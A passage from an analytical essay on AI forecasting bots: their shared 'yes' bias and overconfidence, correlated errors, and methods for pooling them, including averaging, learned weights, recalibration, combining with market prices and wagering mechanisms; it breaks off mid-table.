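Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with ten professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. A one-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.5% and giving it 50%.

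A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals. Metaculus pools a team's forecasts on yes/no questions by taking the median. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, this would have removed most of those errors, so many of the bots were probably biased in the same direction or lacked the same information.

The leading bots usually search for news and combine several models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind these specialised systems. Most studies of bias have tested general-purpose models without web access, and none of the studies below tested the strongest models of late 2026.

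### Which way do the models lean?

An early study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), pooled the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes/no questions. The pool's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but the models showed an acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" too readily.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro found the same upward bias on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. On average, Claude Sonnet's forecasts were 7 percentage points too high, GPT-4o's 12 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14 points.

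Many newer models still have this tilt. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, and a model's score is how far their sum exceeds that. For example, a model that gives 60% for success and 50% for failure scores +10. Fourteen models scored above zero, including GPT-5.4 (+10.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (+4.2). Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero.

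Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism, but it fits a tendency to lean toward "yes" better. An optimist who gives 70% for success and 30% for failure scores zero, because the answers add up to 100%. A score of +10 means the answers add up to 110%, so they are too high by an average of 5 points, even though one is about a good outcome and the other about a bad one. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so the test can't measure how large the error would be on real questions.

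Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, can change the tilt. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this stage and found that it lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. The tilt therefore depends partly on each developer's choices, not only on the text that most models learn from.

On a different task, models erred in the opposite direction. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when particular scientific advances would appear. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model. A model that expects advances too late should underestimate the probability that they will happen by a given date. But the questions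 covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Even an unbiased forecaster would look late on these questions, because they leave out advances that took longer.

Models can also be overconfident, meaning their forecasts are too close to 0 or 1. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong 21% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time.

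Nel's Brier scores are less reliable. Each model had to give a yes/no answer and its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions but gave a number above 50 on 299, so it apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Nel treated these numbers as probabilities of "yes", which probably explains most of the model's very poor score of 0.433. Three of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Only Claude Opus 4.5's numbers broadly matched its answers.

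### How many independent forecasters is a group worth?

If models make similar errors, adding more of them to a group helps less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), then correlates the errors of each pair of models across questions. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77.

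A standard formula turns this into an effective number of forecasters, meaning how many independent forecasters would reduce random error as much as the group does. Suppose N forecasters have random errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance of one forecaster's error. With independent forecasters it would be 1/N times as large, so the effective number is

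N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters and twenty are equivalent to 1.28. As more models are added, the equivalent number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation, or 1.30. (The 1.3 that Spiro gives for three models is actually this ceiling.) With a correlation of 0.2, twenty models would be equivalent to 4.2 independent forecasters, and the ceiling would be 5.

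Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". This conclusion is too strong, because part of the correlation has nothing to do with the models.

### Luck makes errors look alike

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and two unbiased forecasters estimate it with independent random noise of about 0.1. Both forecasts will be about 0.5 too low if the event happens and about 0.5 too high if it doesn't. The outcome's randomness, which affects both forecasters' errors equally, has a variance of 0.25, while each forecaster's own noise has a variance of only 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

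In this case, pooling removes almost all the avoidable error, although the formula's ceiling of 1.04 suggests that pooling is nearly useless. The average of 100 such forecasters would typically miss the true probability by only 0.01. The correlation mostly reflects error that no forecaster could avoid.

Constant bias also does not affect the correlation, because the correlation measures how errors vary around each forecaster's own average. The table shows three pairs of forecasters on questions with a true probability of 0.5, all with the same independent noise of 0.1.

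| Pair | Error correlation | Average of their forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both unbiased | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.3 too high | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| One 0.3 too high, the other 0.3 too low | 0.96 | 0.5 |

A high correlation can occur whether forecasters are unbiased, share a bias, or are two partisans whose biases cancel out. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from yes/no questions that are equally hard to predict.

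Squared errors can also be highly correlated when forecasters' mistakes are independent. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, the average correlation in squared errors was 0.75 between two Claude models and 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. But if events have a true probability of 0.3, the squared errors of two unbiased forecasters with independent noise of 0.1 would have a correlation of 0.80.

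### How much of the 0.77 is shared error?

The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's questions, far better than the models' scores of 0.161 to 0.183. A Brier score includes both the outcome's randomness and the forecaster's avoidable error, so randomness can account for at most about 0.084 of each model's score.

The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163, and a typical pair shared about 0.125 of it. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures to account for the randomness of the outcomes leaves 0.041 shared out of 0.079, a correlation of 0.52. If the outcomes were less random than this, the correlation would be between 0.52 and 0.77. The models did share errors that the crowd avoided, but the effective number of independent models could be closer to 1.5 than to 1.2.

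The same figures imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model, so the models differed enough for pooling to help.

Some of the remaining shared error may come from missing information rather than bias. The models had only the question and its background text, while the crowd could follow the news. If all three models miss the same announcement, their errors will match even if each makes the best possible use of the information it has. Reweighting the models wouldn't help much in that case, but giving them a search engine might.

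### What would show a shared bias?

A calibration curve compares forecasts with how often the events happened. It is better evidence because it averages over many outcomes, so most of the luck cancels out. The table shows this curve for Claude Opus 4.5, using Nel's data on the 300 Kalshi questions.

| Forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
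| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The model was overconfident at both high and low probabilities, and events to which it gave about a 50% chance happened only a third of the time. Across all questions, its average forecast was 44%, and 40% of the events happened, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing only these averages would have hidden the larger errors, because some forecasts were too high and others too low.

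If several models share a bias, their forecasts should differ from the observed frequencies in the same direction at the same probabilities. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* show this pattern to some extent. When any of them gave a forecast near 50%, the events tended to happen less than half the time, as with Claude Opus 4.5. This pattern and the three models' average tilt towards "yes" are together better evidence of a shared bias than the correlation of 0.77.

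Such curves need a lot of data. With only 36 forecasts in the top group, the 69% in the table could easily be off by 8 points or more. The curves can also hide biases that depend on the topic. Forecasts from Spiro's three models were too high by an average of 25 points on technology questions but only 7 points on geopolitical ones, although there were just 24 technology questions.

Even perfect calibration might not make the forecasts much better. Li and colleagues split a Claude Opus model's Brier score into parts, much as Foster and Hart did. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, miscalibration accounted for only 0.012 of the 0.193 score, so correcting the stated probabilities would have lowered it to about 0.181. The model's main weakness was that it couldn't separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

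### Shared mistakes when the answer is fixed

Exam questions avoid the problem of luck because their answers don't depend on a future event. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

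Two models that both get a question wrong can choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time without copying each other or having similar designs. If a question has three wrong answers, and one is tempting enough to attract three quarters of the mistaken models while the others attract an eighth each, two mistaken models choosing independently will match 59% of the time. This is still a shared error for a group, since a vote among the mistaken models would favour the tempting answer.

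Kim and colleagues found that models agree more when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate. The link with accuracy is hard to interpret because accurate models fail mostly on the hardest questions, which may have the most tempting wrong answers. Also, if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) argues that standard measures of diversity partly reflect how accurate the models are.

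*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would achieve this on 98.7%, so the figure doesn't show that some model nearly always knew the answer.

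### Did the models' errors spread to people?

People who consult the models could pick up the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro tracked 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as they should when news arrives. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

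The study is weak evidence that people were unaffected, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also have less reason than most people to copy a model, since they were much more accurate than the models in the study.

Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. This is plausible, but the correlation covers only five topics and is not quite statistically significant.

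### Models compared with partisans

AI models seem less balanced than the two camps in Iowa. All three of Spiro's models leaned towards "yes", as did 14 of the 16 in *OptimismBench*. This is closer to the one-sided example, although the tilts are much smaller than the 0.3 in that example. The fifteen models Douven tested also seem to have leaned towards "yes".

The models still differ enough for some errors to cancel out. In *OptimismBench*, the average answer across all 16 models was 3.7 points too high, but it would have been 4.7 points too high without Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These two models reduced the group's bias by about a fifth, even though both were biased. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, though Grok 4's were less correlated with the rest.

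Asking a question both ways can also correct a tilt towards "yes", though it wouldn't correct partisanship. Bush's supporters would favour Bush however the question was worded, but a model with a "yes" tilt leans towards whichever outcome the question names. If it gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, the second answer implies a 50% chance of success, and averaging the two gives 55%. The two wordings push the forecast in opposite directions, so if the tilt is equally strong in both answers, it cancels out, even with a single model and no unbiased minority. The method doesn't correct overconfidence or supply missing information, so a model that gives 95% for success and 5% for failure still ends up at 95%.

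## Can averaging or learned weights let the better models prevail?

To reduce errors other than a tilt towards "yes", most people who run groups of AI forecasters rely on pooling. The simplest pool, the mean, gives every member equal influence, and its accuracy depends on two quantities:

squared error of the mean = members' average squared error − spread.

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the mean. Aitchison and colleagues trace this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby, and it holds exactly for any question and any forecasts. Because the spread is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average, but it can be much larger than the best member's.

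The table applies the identity to groups of twenty who forecast events with a true probability of 0.5. The scores are expected Brier scores.

| Group | Members' average score | Spread | Score of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided: sixteen answer 0.8, four answer 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.014 | 0.308 |
| Two-sided: nine answer 0.8, seven 0.2, four 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.251 |
| Sixteen answer 0.8, four answer 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 0.282 |

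The one-sided and two-sided groups have equally accurate members on average. The two-sided group's mean is far better only because its members disagree more.

In the last row, four people who answer 0.2 replace the four calibrated members of the one-sided group. Each is as inaccurate as a member of the majority, yet the mean's score improves from 0.308 to 0.282. When most of a group errs in one direction, members who err in the other direction can improve an equal-weight pool more than members who are right.

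More disagreement doesn't always help, because members who disagree more may also be less accurate. Douven cites forecasting data in which the group's errors were larger when its forecasts were more spread out. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), a study of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional forecasters, also rejects the assumption that individual forecasts scatter symmetrically around the true value. Averaging may therefore fail to remove errors even in a group of experts.

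### A model that helps by being different

Aitchison and colleagues asked how to divide five forecasts per question among several models. They used 113 yes/no Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between May and July 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. Each model received the results of a news search before it answered.

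They scored all 101 possible teams with no more than three forecasts from the same model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, although it ranked third when the models forecast alone. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the best score by 0.6 points, and leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

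These differences are small. A gain of 1.7 points is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.8% on every question. Aitchison and colleagues also chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the models more reliable than the sizes of the differences, but even the order might change with other questions.

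GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were largely interchangeable, but neither could replace Grok 4, which was less correlated with them. Nothing in the study suggests that Grok 4 was free of an error the others shared, so it is closer to the four people who answered 0.2 than to a calibrated minority.

### Do learned weights pick out the experts?

Learned weights are the closest counterpart to traders' wealth, because both depend on past outcomes. But a trader becomes richer by forecasting better than the price, whereas a regression finds the combination of forecasts that would have predicted past outcomes best. It may give a large weight to a mediocre model that complements the others, or even give a model a negative weight, so that the pool's forecast falls when that model's rises.

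Douven compared simple averaging with two learned pools, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using the fifteen models whose mean had scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The logistic regression adds up weighted forecasts and converts the total into a probability. Douven fitted both pools on 160 earlier Manifold questions and tested them on the same 94 questions as the mean. The regression had a Brier score of 0.241 and the network 0.264, compared with 0.313 for the mean. Both learned pools also beat every individual model.

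However, a constant forecast of 50% also beats the neural network and achieves almost nine tenths of the regression's improvement over the mean. Much of what the regression learned may have been to discount confident forecasts.

The regression also seems to have learned something about which statements were more likely to be true. Given one statement that proved true and one that proved false, it assigned the true one a higher probability about 63% of the time. The mean did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. With only 94 questions, the margin of error on the 63% is about 11 points.

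Douven also tested whether the regression favored the more accurate models. The size of a model's weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.08), but it tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the other models' errors (0.48). Nine of the fifteen weights were negative.

A second test searched for simple formulas that reproduced the neural network's forecasts. Across 50 searches, the formulas always included the four most accurate models, but also three of the four least accurate. The simplest useful formula subtracted Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converted the difference into a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions.

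These results are evidence against expert selection, but weaker evidence that the pool benefited from complementary errors. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.48 is not quite significant at the 5% level. Regressions also tend to produce unstable and negative weights when their inputs are similar, and 160 questions is only about eleven per weight. The two-model formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, and it gives exactly 50% whenever the two models agree, even if both are almost certain. Its good score may be due more to avoiding extreme probabilities than to any special relationship between the two models.

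### Weaker pairs that beat the strongest model

Peng and colleagues had far more data, with forecasts from 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench. The forecasts were made between July 2024 and June 2026 by models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They arranged the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, and all members of a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. In each group, they tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match or beat the strongest one. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

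At least one weaker pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. Across all pairs, 28% succeeded, compared with 6% when the two forecasters had equal weights. Larger pools brought no steady gain, with success in 12 groups for pools of three and 11 for pools of four or five.

Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as retrospective, because they used the test questions to identify the strongest forecaster and the best pairs. In a group of 18, the other 17 forecasters form 136 pairs, and some may do well by luck. Someone who had to choose a pair in advance would probably succeed less often than 11 times in 16.

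Peng and colleagues' most successful pool adds up the weighted forecasts, but the weights need not add up to 1. In one group, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large a weight of 0.23. If both models forecast 80%, the pool's forecast is about 55%. The pool can therefore correct an error that all its members share, which an ordinary weighted average can't do. The pair scored 0.152, much better than the 0.180 of the group's strongest model, Claude 3 Opus.

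In the same group, 27 of 28 pairs beat Claude 3 Opus with this method, but only two did when Peng and colleagues combined the forecasts on the log-odds scale. The log-odds version always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can make forecasts more or less extreme but can't lower them all. This suggests much of the gain came from correcting a bias towards "yes".

In a group of forecasters on finance questions, the best weighted pair gave one member a weight of zero, leaving only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts multiplied by 0.54. This scored 0.201, better than the 0.247 of the strongest unadjusted model.

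The table divides the 16 main groups by the age of their models. The total weight is for the best pair in each group.

| Groups | Number of groups | Total weight | Groups where a weaker pair succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No models from late 2025 or after | 9 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 8 |
| Some models from late 2025 or after | 7 | 0.99 to 1.06 | 3 |

In the newer groups, the best pairs hardly rescaled the forecasts, and they beat the strongest model less often. The newer models may have had less shared bias to correct, but the groups also answered different questions.

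To see whether rescaling explained their results, Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker forecaster without combining it with another. The best corrected forecaster matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. They conclude that combining two models usually adds something beyond correction.

That is probably right, but the control favours the pairs. There were many more pairs than single forecasters to choose from, so the best pair had more chances to score well by luck. The strongest model was also uncorrected. A fairer test would compare the pairs with a corrected version of that model.

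### Choosing a few good judges

Research on human forecasters comes closer to the idea of a good minority. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) proposed measuring each person's contribution by comparing the group's score with what it would have been without that person. They drop everyone who made the group worse and weight the others by their contributions.

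In the one-sided example, removing one calibrated member raises the mean from 0.740 to 0.753 and worsens its expected score by 0.006. Removing one biased member lowers the mean to 0.737 and improves the score by 0.0015. Given a long enough record, the method would drop all sixteen biased members and keep the four calibrated ones, whose pooled forecast is exactly right.

Budescu and Chen tested this method on 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 current events, and it beat unweighted pools. They replicated the result with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank, and they attribute the method's success to identifying experts who consistently outperform the crowd. Douven did not find this in the learned pools of AI models, possibly because the models differed less in how much they knew than the people did. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that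 ran large forecasting tournaments, the method works best when training or teamwork has created expertise in the crowd.

A positive contribution does not prove that a member is a good forecaster, though. If the minority answered 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would still improve the group's score, while each member of the majority would make it slightly worse. Yet dropping the majority would leave a pool of 0.2, which is as far from the truth as 0.8.

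A simpler method is to average a few people with good records. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommend such small crowds because they combine a minimum level of expertise with some diversity. If someone chose five members of the one-sided group, and these were the four calibrated members and one biased one, the mean would be 0.56. This is much better than 0.74, and it doesn't require precise weights.

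The same review notes that simple averages often beat weighted ones. Weights fitted on a short record partly reflect luck, and the resulting errors can exceed the gains from weighting. As with traders' wealth, identifying the better forecasters takes few questions when the others are badly biased and hundreds when the bias is small.

### Correcting the pool instead of its members

Recalibration can correct a shared, stable bias without identifying the calibrated members. Foster and Hart described this relabelling for a single forecaster, but it also works on a pool. If all twenty forecasters always answer 0.8 and the events happen half the time, recalibration changes 0.8 to 0.5, even though no member is calibrated.

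Correcting a large bias takes few questions. If someone replaces the pool's forecast with the share of n past events that happened, the expected Brier score on events with a probability of 0.5 is 0.25 + 0.25/n. In the one-sided case, this beats the uncorrected mean after five questions. If the biased majority answer 0.6 instead of 0.8, it takes 40 questions. These figures assume that the pool gives the same forecast every time. Real pools give many different forecasts, so someone has to estimate a whole curve relating forecasts to how often events happen.

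Platt scaling is a common way to do this with only two numbers. It converts the forecast to log-odds, multiplies by a slope, adds a constant and converts the result back to a probability. A negative constant lowers every forecast, which corrects a bias towards "yes". A slope below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme.

A few good forecasters can still help by giving the pool information that recalibration can't supply. Suppose half of the events have a probability of 0.9 and half have a probability of 0.1. Sixteen forecasters answer 0.8 every time, while the other four give the correct probability for each event. The median is always 0.8, so the best possible correction turns it into a constant 0.5, which scores 0.25. But the mean is 0.82 for the likely events and 0.66 for the unlikely ones. With a long record, someone could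 learn to convert 0.82 to 0.9 and 0.66 to 0.1, which would score 0.09.

The four informed members are heavily outnumbered, but their forecasts still move the mean slightly, and recalibration can enlarge those movements. This only works if the majority's forecasts are steady. If the majority's forecasts all rise and fall together by about 10 points from one question to the next, those changes will hide much of the 16-point gap, and it would be better to give the four more weight.

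### A supervisor and a fixed correction

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that pools and recalibrates forecasts. Ten copies of an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten. Finally, Platt scaling makes the forecast more extreme.

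The table shows Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One of the ten forecasts, chosen at random | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of the ten, after Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
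| Median of human superforecasters | 0.1110 |

A supervisor that had to pick the best forecast did little better than random choice. Even when it could give its own forecast, it did worse than the mean, and Alur and colleagues observed that it gave too much weight to outliers. It beat the mean only when it could search for new evidence. The ten forecasts came from the same model, so they differed mainly in what each agent had found and how it had reasoned. The supervisor was therefore resolving disagreements about evidence rather than identifying a calibrated minority.

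Scaling improved the score by 0.0064, about four times as much as the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 for both the scaled mean and the complete system, so it isn't clear whether the supervisor improved the score once they had scaled the forecasts.

The correction multiplied the log odds by √3, or about 1.73, and added no constant. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, but leaves 50% unchanged. The multiplier came from theoretical work and was not fitted to the benchmark. Fitting Platt scaling on the benchmark gave a score of 0.1071, while fitting it on an older set of questions gave 0.1104. Fitting on the older questions still helped, but only about half as much as fitting on the benchmark.

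A correction for hedging makes a shared bias worse. In the one-sided example, a slope of √3 would turn 0.74 into 0.86 and worsen the expected score from 0.308 to 0.38. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that scaling helps only if the forecast is already on the right side of 50%.

Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge too much, whereas Nel found that models were overconfident on Kalshi questions. The two findings needn't conflict, because Nel's models answered alone and without a search engine, while Alur and colleagues averaged ten agents that had searched the news. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, and Peng and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that an average can need recalibration even when every member is calibrated. A correction copied from one system to the other could push the forecasts in the wrong direction.

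### Combining a model with a market price

Alur and colleagues also combined their system's forecasts with market prices, using weights that added up to 1. They forecast 322 prediction markets that resolved in April and May 2025, at five dates each, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI system 0.126. The best combination gave the AI a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

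By the weighted version of the identity, a gain of this size implies that the AI system and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points. The system was less accurate than the market price, but its forecasts were different enough that combining the two improved on the price. In this respect it resembles Grok 4 in the team of five. The five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the sample contains less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

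The same method failed on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from markets. The AI system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, but the combination scored 0.079, worse than the AI alone. There were too few questions to determine the right weight, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 42% to 100%.

### When the track record misleads

Learned weights and recalibration depend on past accuracy predicting future accuracy. A language model's past accuracy may instead reflect training leakage, meaning that the model has seen the outcomes in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of Douven's questions that resolved before its training data ended and on only 44% of those that resolved later.

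Leakage can also change which models look best. When Douven moved from the original set of 208 questions to the 94 that no model could have seen in training, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. On the first set, a pool of small models that run on a personal computer had a Brier score 36% higher, or worse, than a pool of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models. On the second set the gap was 9%.

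Fitting weights on the leaked questions might therefore reward memory instead of forecasting ability. Douven's own weights come from such questions. Douven considers this a handicap that the learned pools overcame, since the test questions were free of leakage, but weights fitted on a record without leakage might differ.

Search engines can leak outcomes too. Alur and colleagues asked one for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and received the price from July 2025, because the page contained a live feed. They estimate that 1.65% of their system's search results revealed later information, too little to change its score much. When they tried gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, 17% of its searches leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. Its score of 0.108 on the market questions was the best of any model they tested. Learning weights from those scores would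 have given the most influence to the model that benefited most from leaks.

The reliable remedy is to record forecasts before the outcomes are known, as ForecastBench does. But this is slow. Developers replace models every few months, and a new version may not have the old one's biases. Peng and colleagues' split doesn't test for this, because it assigned questions to fitting or testing at random, not by date.

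The fitted weights suggest that a correction fitted to older models can be wrong for newer ones. The best pairs of older models had total weights as low as 0.66, while the total was close to 1 for groups with newer models. Keeping a total weight of 0.68 after switching to newer models that no longer needed the correction would turn two accurate forecasts of 90% into a pooled forecast of 61%.

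## Can AI forecasters be made to stake on their predictions?

A fixed weight gives a model the same influence on every question, whether or not it has relevant information. Stakes let a forecaster risk a lot on one question and nothing on the next. Nobody outside the group has to know what information each forecaster has, which helps when models have private data or tools.

In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster submits a forecast and a wager. The pool is the average of the forecasts, weighted by the wagers, and the forecasters win or lose money after the outcome. A standard version for human forecasters, by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues, is the weighted-score wagering mechanism. It pays each member

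wager × (own score − average score of all members, weighted by wagers).

The score comes from a proper scoring rule in which higher is better, such as one minus the squared error. The payouts add up to zero, so members who forecast better than average take money from the rest.

Suppose a forecaster wagers w and scores s, while the others wager W in total and have a weighted average score of b. The payout is then

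(s − b) × wW/(w + W).

The fraction on the right always grows with w, so a forecaster should wager as much as the rules allow if it expects to beat the others, and nothing otherwise. A forecaster with a small expected advantage therefore gets as much influence as one with a large expected advantage.

### A charge that grows with the wager

Luo, Pennock and Wang proposed a way around this in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, which they published in July 2026. Their mechanism, WALLA, pays

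w(s − b − cw),

where b depends only on the other members and c is a positive constant. If A is the advantage that a forecaster expects to have over the others, the expected payout is wA − cw². Its slope is A − 2cw, which is zero at

w = A/(2c).

This is the best wager when A is positive. When A is zero or negative, any wager loses money on average, so the best wager is zero. A forecaster who expects twice the advantage should wager twice as much. Luo and colleagues set c to ½ in their experiments, which makes the best wager equal to A.

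A member's forecast affects its payout only through its own score, so a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty, even if the member would revise its forecast after seeing the others. The older mechanism guarantees this only for members that would keep their forecasts unchanged. In exchange, the operator may have to add money, but at most 0.5 per question when c is ½ and scores are between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of members.

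Luo and colleagues offer two ways to calculate b. The first averages the other members' scores, which lets someone with no knowledge of the question make a profit. If two others forecast 0.5 and 0.8 with equal wagers, a forecast of 0.65 beats their average score by 0.0225 whatever the outcome, because averaging the forecasts removes their spread from the squared error. The second scores the others' average forecast instead, which removes this guaranteed profit. The two methods performed similarly in the experiments.

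### A calibrated model against a biased one

Suppose two models forecast events with a true probability of 0.5. One is calibrated and answers 0.5, and the other answers 0.8. The calibrated model always scores 0.75. The biased model scores 0.96 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.66, so the calibrated model leads by 0.09 on average.

The biased model uses its own forecast of 80% to calculate expected scores, which gives 0.84 for itself and 0.09 less for its rival. Each model's expected advantage, calculated this way, equals the squared difference between the two forecasts. Both models therefore wager 0.09, and the pooled forecast is 65%, the same as the simple average.

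In the one-sided group of twenty, stakes based on belief help a little. If everyone knows the other forecasts and wagers but still trusts their own forecast, each of the four calibrated members wagers about twice as much as each biased member, which lowers the pooled forecast from 0.74 to 0.70. But the calibrated members wager more because they disagree with most of the group, and a mistaken minority would do the same. If sixteen members answered 0.5 and four answered 0.8, the wagers would move the pooled forecast from 0.56 to 0.60, further from the truth.

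### Learning how much to wager

The biased model in the pair expects to gain 0.004 per question but actually loses 0.012. It could learn from these losses without improving its forecasts. A member who knows its wager and payout can calculate its score advantage on any past question:

s − b = payout/w + cw.

If the event doesn't happen, the biased model loses 0.039 on its wager of 0.09. The formula gives an advantage of −0.39, so the model should have wagered nothing.

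Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network for each language model to set that model's wagers. The network reads the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model after it has processed the question, and learns from the wagers that would have been best on past questions. The language model itself doesn't change, so it could keep answering 0.8 while its network learned to stake very little on that answer.

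The training method can still make a biased model wager too much. The biased model has an advantage of +0.21 when the event happens and −0.39 when it doesn't. Because wagers can't be negative, the best wagers in hindsight are 0.21 and zero, which average 0.105. If nothing in the hidden state reveals which events will happen, the network learns to wager about 0.105, even though the model loses on average. The table compares three ways of setting the wagers.

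| How the models set their wagers | Calibrated model | Biased model | Pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each trusts its own forecast | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
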